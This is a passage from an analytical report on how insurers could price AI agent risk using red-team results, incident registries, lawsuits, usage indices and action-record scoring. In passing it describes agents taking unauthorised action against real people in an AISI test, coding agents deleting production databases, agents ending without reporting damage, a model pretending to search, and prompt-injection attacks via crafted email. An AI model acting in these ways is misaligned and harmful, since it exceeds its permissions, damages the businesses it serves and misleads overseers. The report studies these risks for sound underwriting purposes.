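A new agent has no logs, so the insurer would have to rely on records from similar businesses or on expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with separate estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and the harm they cause. The researchers asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, how scores on two cyber benchmarks would change each estimate. They acknowledge significant uncertainty in the results. Because the estimates are separate, an insurer can at least see whether two experts disagree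 about the number of attacks or about the chance that one succeeds.

Even a good estimate of the attempt rate can go out of date quickly, because the rate depends partly on what an attack costs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run cost about $50. If attacks on real companies become cheaper at a similar pace, insurers who rely on last year's logs will underestimate next year's attempts.

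### Whether red teaming limits the size of a loss

Trout and colleagues make a stronger claim about severity. They write that red teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution" and that a system that resists sustained attack has much less risk of an extreme loss.

A successful attack gives an insurer useful information about severity. If testers get an agent to hand over 50,000 customer records, a loss of that size is possible. But this is only a minimum for the worst possible loss, and an insurer needs a maximum. Testers who get nothing have shown only that they did not find a way in with the time, skill and access they had. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some red teaming serves as an "existence proof", which can show that a failure is possible but can't rule one out.

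There is good evidence that a test can understate risk when it finds no dangerous capability or successful attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reported in September 2026 that the model had solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. About three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into its hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but an insurer that took the first as the limit of the model's abilities would have underestimated them. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks kept increasing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of new ones. They also point out that newer attacks easily beat defences against which earlier attacks had reportedly never succeeded.

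The rule of three doesn't support the claim, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that the testers didn't try. Trout and colleagues elsewhere describe red teaming more cautiously, as showing how badly a system fails "under a given level of adversarial pressure". That description is defensible, but red-team results still don't set an upper limit on the loss that a more capable attacker could cause.

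The claim does hold when something other than the model's judgement limits the damage. Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $200 and stops all refunds once the agent has issued $5,000 in a day. If staff check the accounts every two days, an attacker who completely fools the agent can still take at most $10,000 before they notice. The red team's job is then to check that the agent can't change or get around the payment system's limits.

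Such a limit covers only one kind of loss. If the same agent can read every customer's records, the cap on refunds does not reduce a privacy claim. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. They also distinguish defences that block an attack by design from those that try to recognise it, which an inventive attacker can evade. Only the first kind justifies assuming a lower maximum loss.

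An agent's permissions affect its risk even when nobody is attacking it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber test that gave AI agents access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run.

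Even a firm maximum isn't enough to calculate mean severity. The policy limit already caps what the insurer pays on a claim, but the insurer also needs to know how often losses will be large. Suppose most attack claims cost $2,000 but red teamers have shown that a $100,000 loss is possible. With that same finding, mean severity is about $2,100 if 1 attack claim in 1,000 is that large, and $6,900 if 1 in 20 is.

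### Red-team statistics that would help an underwriter

Underwriters would learn more from success rates at several budgets than from a single overall rate. AISI reported results on an earlier simulated network in roughly this form, giving the average number of steps completed, out of 32, for each amount of computing used, along with the number of runs behind the averages. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. A success rate alone would put Opus 4.6 at zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step. For an insured agent, the budget could be the tester's hours or dollars, which an underwriter could compare with what a criminal would gain from a successful attack.

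The time to the first failure is also useful, provided that testers report unsuccessful attempts. Suppose five equally skilled testers each have 40 hours to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. The average of the three successful times is about 17 hours, but this leaves out the 80 hours spent by the other two. Dividing the total of 132 hours by three gives one success per 44 hours of testing, assuming the chance of success is the same in every hour.

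Testers should also report the largest dollar loss they reached on a copy of the system with the same permissions as the live one. A finding of "unauthorised refund possible" could describe a single $20 refund or repeated refunds up to the daily limit.

Finally, an underwriter needs results from tests run after the business has fixed the problems. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. The second round should repeat the old attacks and search for new ones. OpenAI repeats attacks from earlier testing periods to check that its models still resist them. This is a good test of the repairs, but it can't reveal new weaknesses.

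The fresh search has to be long to support a discount. If the five testers return after the repairs and spend all 200 hours without success, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 3 ÷ 200, or one success per 67 hours, which is only about a third lower than the original estimate of one per 44 hours.

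## Incident reports, lawsuits and usage counts

A red team can't measure how often failures happen in normal use. Incident databases record real failures, mostly from news stories, court papers and researchers' announcements, but they leave out exposure, meaning how much each system was used. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents for one company's agent and 5 for another's. If the first agent handled 100 million tasks and the second handled 5 million, their frequencies are 0.2 and 1 per million tasks. The second agent's incident rate is five times as high, but the database alone would show only that it had fewer incidents.

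### What 487 agent incidents can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents, dating from 2022 to September 2026. It merges duplicate reports, so an event covered in ten articles counts once. It also records how each event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
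|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the records, 38 percent involve real harm, but that share mostly reflects how many harmless demonstrations researchers published. Another 285 would have lowered it to 24 percent without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate failure rates or compare vendors.

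The registry's figures on autonomy don't justify charging much more to insure autonomous agents than assistants. Among records in which a generative AI system took the action, 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents involved harm, compared with 8 percent of those about assistants. The assistant figure is low because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm. Among attacks and failures in actual use, harm occurred in 30 of 33 records for autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants. Autonomous agents may still be riskier per task, but the registry can't show whether they are.

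The registry is also a poor guide to severity. A malicious campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, and so does a single deleted database. Public sources reported financial losses too rarely for the researchers to analyse them.

The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Its 92 failures without an attacker include agents that ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases, and found that every InjecAgent case involved an attacker's hidden instructions. An insurer that relied on InjecAgent alone would have no evidence about failures without an attacker, which have already caused harm.

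### The harms and defendants on record

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Sellers (2026) reported on the study in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* in October 2026, two weeks after its publication. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) includes its main counts.

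Of the 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84 percent) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 (60 percent) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. Sellers notes that businesses that only use AI rarely appear in either count.

An insurer covering a retailer's customer-service agent could set aside most of this evidence, because at most 114 of the incidents and 99 of the lawsuits could resemble the retailer's risk, and many of those probably don't. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the incidents it examined harmed people who weren't using the system, and that malicious use was a common cause. According to the paper, reporting bias may also hide how common such harms are.

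Lawsuits are closer to insurance claims than incidents are, because a liability policy typically pays for the policyholder's legal defence even if the case fails. But the number of lawsuits depends on lawyers and courts as well as on AI failures. CSIS cites data from the insurer Testudo showing that the cumulative number of US generative AI lawsuits grew 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. A cumulative count cannot fall, and this one isn't adjusted for the number of businesses using AI, which also grew quickly.

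Court opinions are an even narrower source, since a case that settles early may never produce one. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examined US federal opinions about all kinds of AI and found that 77 percent of the defendants were corporations. It also found large gaps between the harms in incident databases and those that reach the courts.

### Comparing incidents with usage

Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing measure of exposure and develop an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index for incidents and another for usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

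The incident index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports
- OpenAI's counts of user notices, moderation actions and reports to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits involving generative AI

The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, the number of daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending has double weight because the other series mostly measure consumer use.

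By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26.

- Incident growth: √3.77 = 1.94, or about 94 percent a year
- Usage growth: √19.26 = 4.39, or about 339 percent a year
- Ratio in 2025: 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196, a fall of about 80 percent in two years

Trout and colleagues round the growth rates to 100 and 350 percent. They also recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out. With any single series left out, the 2025 ratio was between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried. The exception used only the two companies' own figures for incidents, and most of those figures don't go back to 2023.

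The size of the fall depends heavily on which incidents are compared with which kind of usage.

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Average fall in the ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–2025 | 56% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 71% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 65% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 12.5% |

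Only the last row takes both numbers from the same provider, and it shows by far the smallest fall. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. That is possible, but the other rows have problems too. Business spending grew 25-fold, partly, perhaps, because businesses paid for more computing per task. Token counts have the same weakness, because models that reason at length can use far more tokens on the same job. If an agent used ten times as many tokens to process a refund and made just as many mistakes, its incidents per token would fall by 90 percent.

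Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the incident index "a very noisy signal" because it mixes actual harm, harm alleged in court and harm that a company prevented by banning an account. They had only three years of data, with several gaps in 2023, and their usage figures reflect consumers more than business agents. They conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

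Even that conclusion is less secure than 44 out of 45 combinations suggests. Leaving out a series can show whether the result depends on it, but can't correct an error shared by several series. If journalists, victims and lawyers all pursue a smaller share of AI failures as the technology becomes familiar, the ratio will fall whichever series remains.

Insurers shouldn't use the index to adjust a premium, because the ratio covers everything from child-safety reports to copyright suits and doesn't measure whether customer-service agents now make fewer costly mistakes. For example, an insurer that had priced the retailer's agent at $200,000 using 2023 data shouldn't multiply that by 0.196 and charge $39,200.

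### When reporting changes but risk does not

A database contains only the failures that somebody reports, so

Recorded frequency = true frequency × share reported

The recorded frequency of failures changes if the share reported changes. The example below uses the index's growth figures but assumes that agents fail as often in 2025 as in 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 192.6 million |
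| Failures, at 1 per 10,000 tasks | 1,000 | 19,260 |
| Share reported | 10% | 1.96% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 377 |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 10 | 1.96 |

If the share of incidents reported dropped by a factor of five, the recorded frequency would fall by 80 percent even though the agents were no safer. Under-reporting would have to grow that much to explain the whole fall in the index, and nobody has measured whether it did. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting biases the AI Incident Database more than the extra attention AI now gets does. If so, the database understates the growth in incidents.

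An increase in reporting can also be mistaken for an increase in failures. If a new law raised the share of incidents reported from 2 to 20 percent, the recorded frequency would rise tenfold in a year even if the actual frequency stayed the same, and an insurer might raise its prices needlessly. Changes to the reporting rules for driverless car crashes cause the same problem.

Companies rarely report their own AI failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of those 1,901. The rest are known only because someone else made them public, and outsiders are much less likely to expose an agent that quietly corrupts a company's internal records than a chatbot that insults a customer.

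An insurer might estimate the total number of AI incidents from the overlap between two incident databases, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one database lists 200 incidents, the other 150, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,000. This works only if the lists are independent. Two databases that follow the same news outlets will share more incidents, perhaps 75, which lowers the estimate to 400. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 original candidates, but they warn that the overlap can't show how many events went undisclosed, because their sources were neither independent nor a random sample.

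Even insurers' own claims records undercount AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which says many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. Employees may also use AI tools without approval, so the business may not know that AI played a part in a loss. When insurers start to label these claims, the recorded number of AI claims will jump even if losses stay the same.

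### Claims that arrive years late

Some losses take years to become claims. A customer who follows bad advice from a financial agent may not notice the loss until the investment fails, and may then spend another year finding a lawyer. Insurers set aside money for claims "incurred but not yet reported", where the failure has happened but nobody has made a claim.

Suppose an insurer's policyholders have 50 claimable failures every year. Customers report 20 of them in the same year, 20 the next year and 10 the year after. At the end of 2026, the insurer's records look like this:

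| Year of failure | Reported in the same year | One year later | Two years later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | Not yet known | 40 |
| 2026 | 20 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 20 |

Claims seem to have fallen by 60 percent in two years, from 50 for 2024 to 20 for 2026, but only because recent failures have had less time to turn into claims. Actuaries usually correct for this with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that claim totals for newer years will grow in the same proportion as those for older years did. The 2024 total grew from 20 to 50, so the insurer multiplies the 20 claims for 2026 by 2.5 and expects 50.

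That assumption is risky for AI agents. If better monitoring meant that customers reported 35 of the 50 failures in the first year, the same method would predict about 88 claims. The law could also change the pattern. The RAND study describes a "legal shock", in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common AI practice grounds for a lawsuit, and companies then face claims for things they did years earlier. The insurer would have no older claims to use in predicting them.

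The policy's wording determines which year's premium pays for a late claim. Many general liability policies cover harm that occurs during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. Cyber and professional liability policies more often cover claims made during the policy year, so the insurer knows its total claims sooner. But next year's policy may have to pay for failures by a version of the agent that the business has already replaced.

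### Company figures that include a denominator

A few AI companies publish problem rates with a denominator. For example, OpenAI measured the rate of "calculator hacking" after release to check its simulated deployment. This is a true failure rate, but a user who gets a correct sum from a model that only pretended to search has probably lost nothing.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, this would be about 1.2 million people a week. The figure describes the users' condition and doesn't show that the model replied badly. For an insurer, it is closer to a measure of exposure than of claim frequency, because it counts the people for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous. To estimate claim frequency, the insurer would also need to know how often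 the model replies badly to these users and how often a bad reply leads to a claim.

Insurers' own data cover real claims but not AI use. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to show how AI is changing cyber risk. Because an insurer knows how many policyholders it has, it can calculate how often claims occur. For example, 11 claims in a year among 110,000 policyholders would be 1 per 10,000. But that rate doesn't account for how much AI each policyholder uses. Insurers would have to get that information from model providers, as Trout and colleagues suggest.

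### What reporting rules would collect

Laws could require reports that companies would not make voluntarily, but the existing rules were written for other purposes. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so insurers can't count on seeing the reports. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers don't have to report how much people used the model or what the incident cost.

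In the US, both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report safety problems voluntarily. CSIS says the database would supply the missing data on the frequency and severity of losses. This is doubtful because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the aviation system's own guidance is that its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency. Voluntary reports are a good way to learn why things go wrong, and an AI version of the system would serve that purpose, but it would give insurers another count of incidents without a measure of exposure.

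The table compares these rules with three other proposals from Trout and colleagues. The entries for the proposals are judgements of what each would probably collect.

| Rule or proposal | Exposure | Loss amounts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| Voluntary NIST database | Only if NIST asks for it | Only if NIST asks for them |
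| Mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, like the US rules for cyber incidents | No | Perhaps, for losses that matter to investors |
| Incident database shared by insurers | Number of policies, and usage if model providers share it | Yes, from paid claims |
| Insurers' reports to regulators on their AI cover | Number of policies | Yes, as totals |

Mandatory disclosure could also become less informative over time. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' cyber risk warnings in securities filings were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after US guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whatever their actual risk.

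The last proposal in the table is the least ambitious but would help most with pricing. Regulators would ask insurers for the number of AI policies in force, the premiums they charged and their loss ratios (losses divided by premiums). If the market had 5,000 policies, $10 million in premiums and a loss ratio of 60 percent, losses would be $6 million, or $1,200 per policy. That figure is a pure premium, although it averages very different businesses and would exclude every loss covered by an older policy that doesn't mention AI.

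NIST could make its database more useful for pricing by asking companies to report how many tasks their agents handle, even in periods with no incidents. Suppose ten companies each run a million tasks and two of them have one incident each. If only those two report their usage, the incident rate would appear to be 1 per million tasks, five times the true rate of 0.2.

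## From a failed task to an insured loss

An insurer could not set a price even with a complete count of an agent's failures and the number of tasks it attempted. Most failures never lead to a payment, and the size of a payment depends heavily on what the agent had access to when it made the mistake.

### What has to happen before an insurer pays

Suppose the retailer's agent gets 100 of every 10,000 tasks wrong. The shares below are invented, but they produce the claim rate of 1.0 per 10,000 from the credibility example. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

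| Condition | Share that meets it | Failures left per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | | 100 |
| The mistake costs somebody money | 20% | 20 |
| Somebody notices the loss | 50% | 10 |
| The retailer has to bear it | 50% | 5 |
| The policy covers it | 40% | 2 |
| The loss is larger than the deductible | 50% | 1 |

An error in any of these shares changes the price in proportion. If people noticed every loss instead of half of them, claims would double even though the agent was no worse.

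Some serious failures cause no financial loss. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Kumar and colleagues list this as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

Businesses can't rely on an AI agent to tell them about a loss. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models control of test databases. At least a fifth of the damaging runs ended without a usable report, usually because the agent reached its 15-turn limit before writing one. Late discovery can make a loss much larger. According to a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, reposted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a ransomware attack that uses AI and gets as far as stealing and encrypting data can cost 1,000 times as much as one caught early.

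Somebody then has to work out who is responsible. Trout and colleagues give the example of a policy that excludes errors originating in the underlying model. The claims adjuster may have to run the same prompts on that model alone, without the policyholder's software, to see where the error came from. If the business kept no logs, the adjuster has little evidence beyond the policyholder's account. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

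A policy's wording can rule out a payment even when the cause of the loss is clear. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Insurance Journal reports that most cyber policies are written for losses from a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) points out that an agent deleting records with valid credentials may not count as such an event, because there is no intruder. A policy that covers AI may still have a lower limit for AI claims. In Salangsang's example, a business with $5 million of cyber cover can collect only $500,000 on an AI claim.

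### The same mistake in different deployments

Kaya and colleagues also tested how much the damage from a mistake depends on the database. They wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating too many rows, and used a script to run them on four database systems. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, they could restore every protected row that the mistakes had destroyed. But on two systems, an administrator account created by mistake survived the restoration.

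They then let six small models work on nine database systems that were left on their default settings. Permanent loss of protected rows ranged from none in 432 runs on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes a table, to 15 percent of runs on MySQL and SQLite. The range across models was about as wide, from 3.0 to 16.8 percent. An underwriter who asked only which model a business used would miss a large part of the risk. The exact rates are less useful, because in more than half of the runs with a loss the agent destroyed only a spare copy of a table. The researchers had also cleared a MySQL log that might have helped rebuild the data.

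On four of the systems, restricting the agent's permissions as the vendors recommended left the loss of original data almost unchanged, partly because the agent could still delete individual rows. An insurer should therefore ask which deletions remain possible before it gives a discount for restricted access.

Kaya and colleagues describe three real deletions, at PocketOS, at DataTalks.Club and by the Replit agent. In all three, the business got its data back from a copy the agent could not reach. Salangsang's account of PocketOS mentions the lost backups but not the recovery. An insurer that estimated severity from that account would record the loss of a whole database, when the real cost was probably closer to the cost of the interruption.

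*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) assigns dollar values to four kinds of customer. It sets the deductible at 5 percent of the exposed assets, up to $2,000, and the limit at 80 percent of those assets or $5,000, whichever is larger. The last column applies these rules to an agent that destroys everything it can reach.

| Customer's use of the agent | Average assets exposed | Deductible | Limit | Insurer pays |
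|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only lookups | $2,000 | $100 | $5,000 | $1,900 |
| Customer support | $12,000 | $600 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Coding | $35,000 | $1,750 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The same destructive command costs the insurer about 100 times as much at the financial firm as at the read-only customer.

### Pricing the customer, task and action record together

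Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer should price each combination of customer, task and action record, and not the model. The action record is the log of what the agent did, step by step. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting, and fixed rules then score it on five points:

- irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion
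- reach, meaning how many files, records or people the action affects
- uncertainty about whether the action was right
- timing within the task
- attribution, meaning how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss

The score for an action is

Irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four

An action that the business can fully reverse therefore scores zero, however far it reaches. The score for the whole record, R, is 60 percent of the average action score plus 40 percent of the average among the worst fifth of actions. This stops a long series of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous one. A standard S-shaped curve turns R into a probability of failure:

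p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The expected claim is then

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the limit and ρ the share of the remaining loss that the customer keeps. The factor v reduces the claim when the log is only weak evidence of the cause.

In one worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database to the new format. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.08. Converting the database is hard to reverse and affects many records, so it scores 0.62:

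0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

Xu and colleagues calculate an R of 0.29 and a failure probability of 22 percent, which gives an expected loss of $6,453 with $29,200 at stake. But they used only the worst action for the second part of R, while their rule requires the worst fifth, here two actions. Following the rule gives an R of 0.18, a probability of 13 percent and an expected loss of about $3,800. This small scoring choice changes the price by 40 percent, and without claims data an insurer can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

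### What the experiments tested

The main experiment used a portfolio of 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every task was off by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on the customer, task and action record.

That is a 97 percent reduction, but the loss amounts come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, not from real claims. For each simulated task, they drew a hidden failure probability and generated the agent's actions from it with a little noise. They then multiplied the same probability by an average loss for that type of task to get the "correct" price, so the action record nearly determined it. The method also used the record of the task it was pricing, whereas an insurer setting an annual premium has only records of earlier tasks.

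An insurer could get part of the improvement without any action records by pricing each of the four task types separately. In the researchers' scenarios, the expected loss is about $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for a coding task, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for a document task. A single price set at the average, $19,900, would undercharge financial tasks by about $55,000 and overcharge the others by $17,000 to $20,000, so the other tasks would subsidize the financial ones.

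Real records contain a much weaker signal than the simulated ones. The researchers tested whether their scores predicted which tasks had failed in 5,000 records from coding agents. Given one failed and one successful task, their model scored the failed one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. R alone did so 55 percent of the time. In the simulation, the estimated and true failure probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

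Xu and colleagues also had an expert check the labels on 300 of the coding records, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the expert had assigned labels independently instead of checking suggested ones. The expert fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss for only 54 percent of the records and partly accepted it for the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

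A further experiment used 1,000 records of finished coding tasks to test whether reviewing risky actions would reduce the largest losses. The method sends an action for review when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review, which is $80 for a coding customer. It would cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, to $3,069, while reviewing 19 percent of the tasks. Stopping every action from a list of dangerous types would leave that average at $5,018 and require reviews of 26 percent. Nobody actually stopped the agents, so the 72 percent reduction depends on how much of each loss the researchers assumed a review would prevent.

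The comparison between the two review rules is more useful than either dollar figure. An insurer could replace the assumed losses with losses from its own claims and rerun the comparison.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many past records an insurer needs before action records improve its prices. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number grows in proportion to

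d × B⁴ ÷ Δ²

Here d is the number of features in a record, B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the amount by which the action records can reduce the squared pricing error.

Giving an agent a defined role keeps d small. If the agent takes at most 20 steps and each step has 10 features, d is at most 200. If it may take 500 steps with 100 features each, d could be 50,000, and the insurer would need about 250 times as many records. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tools or tasks, so d has no limit that an insurer could write into a contract. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can learn a price for a refund agent or a code reviewer, but not for an agent that chooses its own goals.

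The theorem doesn't fully prove that conclusion, because it gives a number of records that is sufficient, and a better method might need fewer. Xu and colleagues accept that predicting a general agent's losses may be possible in principle. Their argument is partly practical: a customer has to know which activities the premium covers, and an adjuster has to be able to check them. The proof also assumes that the records are independent and come from an unchanging source. An update to the agent could therefore make the old records misleading, and failures shared by many customers need a separate formula.

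The formula gives insurers another reason to set policy limits, which cap B, the largest possible loss. If B doubles and the records become no more informative, the number of records needed rises 16-fold.

### Borrowing loss amounts from other errors

An insurer with few AI claims can estimate severity from similar mistakes by people or ordinary software. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and that the same is true of data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. The comparison is reasonable for a single mistake, because a customer who loses $10,000 on bad advice loses the same amount whether a person or a chatbot gave it.

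The comparison with human error is weaker when an agent repeats its mistake. An employee who misunderstands a refund rule might make five wrong refunds before a colleague notices, while an agent could make fifty in an hour. The insurer's cost then depends on how the policy counts them. If each wrong refund loses $2,000 and the deductible is $2,000, the insurer pays nothing when the policy treats the fifty losses as separate events and $98,000 when it treats them as one. Records of human error can't be used to determine how to count the losses, so Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state what makes several losses a single event.

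Few documented AI losses have dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues list $812 for Air Canada's chatbot, a $5,000 court sanction in *Mata v. Avianca* over legal citations that an AI invented, and about $47,000 for an agent that got stuck in a loop and used up computing time. These losses average about $17,600, but that figure would be a poor basis for a price because the Air Canada loss is smaller than a $2,000 deductible and many professional liability policies exclude court sanctions.

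The researchers' estimates for financial tasks rely on a much larger loss that involved no AI agent. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out masses of mistaken orders and cost about $460 million. Adding this loss to the three AI losses raises the average from $17,600 to $115 million. Xu and colleagues treat it as an extreme case, but nothing in the public record shows how often an AI agent would cause a similar loss.

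Their full list has 31 public events, and the dollar amounts don't all measure the same thing. Some are settlements, while the $500 million for Delta's disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike update is the airline's own figure, which is disputed. The researchers also sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into their categories of loss. This checks that the categories are broad enough, but doesn't help estimate how often AI agents cause such losses or how large the losses are.

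Insurers' first AI claims may not be a much better guide for the retailer. According to LiveNews.co.nz, Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including vehicle accidents that claimants blame on AI safety systems and lawsuits from shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. It expects such cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Allianz separates losses that an AI system causes directly from business disputes about AI, crimes that AI makes easier, and interruptions that last longer because a business depends on AI. For the retailer's agent, an insurer should start with the direct losses, because the others would add costs that tests of the agent don't measure.

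### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Suppose the retailer starts selling to other businesses, so its agent handles fewer but larger orders. The agent now completes 100,000 tasks a year, and the insurer assumes a mean claim of $20,000.

- Expected claims: 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 a year
- Expected loss: 10 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year

This equals the earlier pure premium for a million tasks with $2,000 claims, but the total now comes from ten claims instead of a hundred. Claim sizes will also vary, and in a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large losses make up much of the total cost. Xu and colleagues use lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for support tasks and 1.5 for financial tasks. The table applies both standard deviations to the retailer and keeps the mean claim at $20,000.

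| Claim sizes | Median claim | Share of cost from the largest 5% of claims | Standard deviation of the yearly total | Expected loss with a $100,000 limit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | $20,000 | 5% | $63,000 | $200,000 |
| Spread of Xu's support tasks | $12,100 | 26% | $104,000 | $191,000 |
| Spread of Xu's financial tasks | $6,500 | 44% | $195,000 | $159,000 |

With the widest spread, the largest 5 percent of claims exceed about $77,000. A year with ten claims has a 60 percent chance of including none of these, and the other 95 percent of claims average only about $11,700. In most years, the insurer would therefore see an average well below the true mean and might cut its price. If one of the ten claims then cost $200,000 and the other nine averaged $11,700, the overall average would rise to about $30,500, and the insurer might raise its price too far.

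Xu and colleagues found that even good estimates of the expected loss did not keep a simulated insurer solvent. When they added 30 percent of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases to the premium, premiums covered claims and expenses in only 24 percent of simulations. Adding 100 percent of that average raised this to 80 percent, but fewer customers bought the cover.

With the widest spread, the retailer's insurer would need about 212 claims to estimate mean severity with a standard error of 20 percent, which would take 21 years at ten claims a year. With the $100,000 limit, it would need about 53 claims, which would take a little over five years.

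## Whether test results hold in use and after model updates

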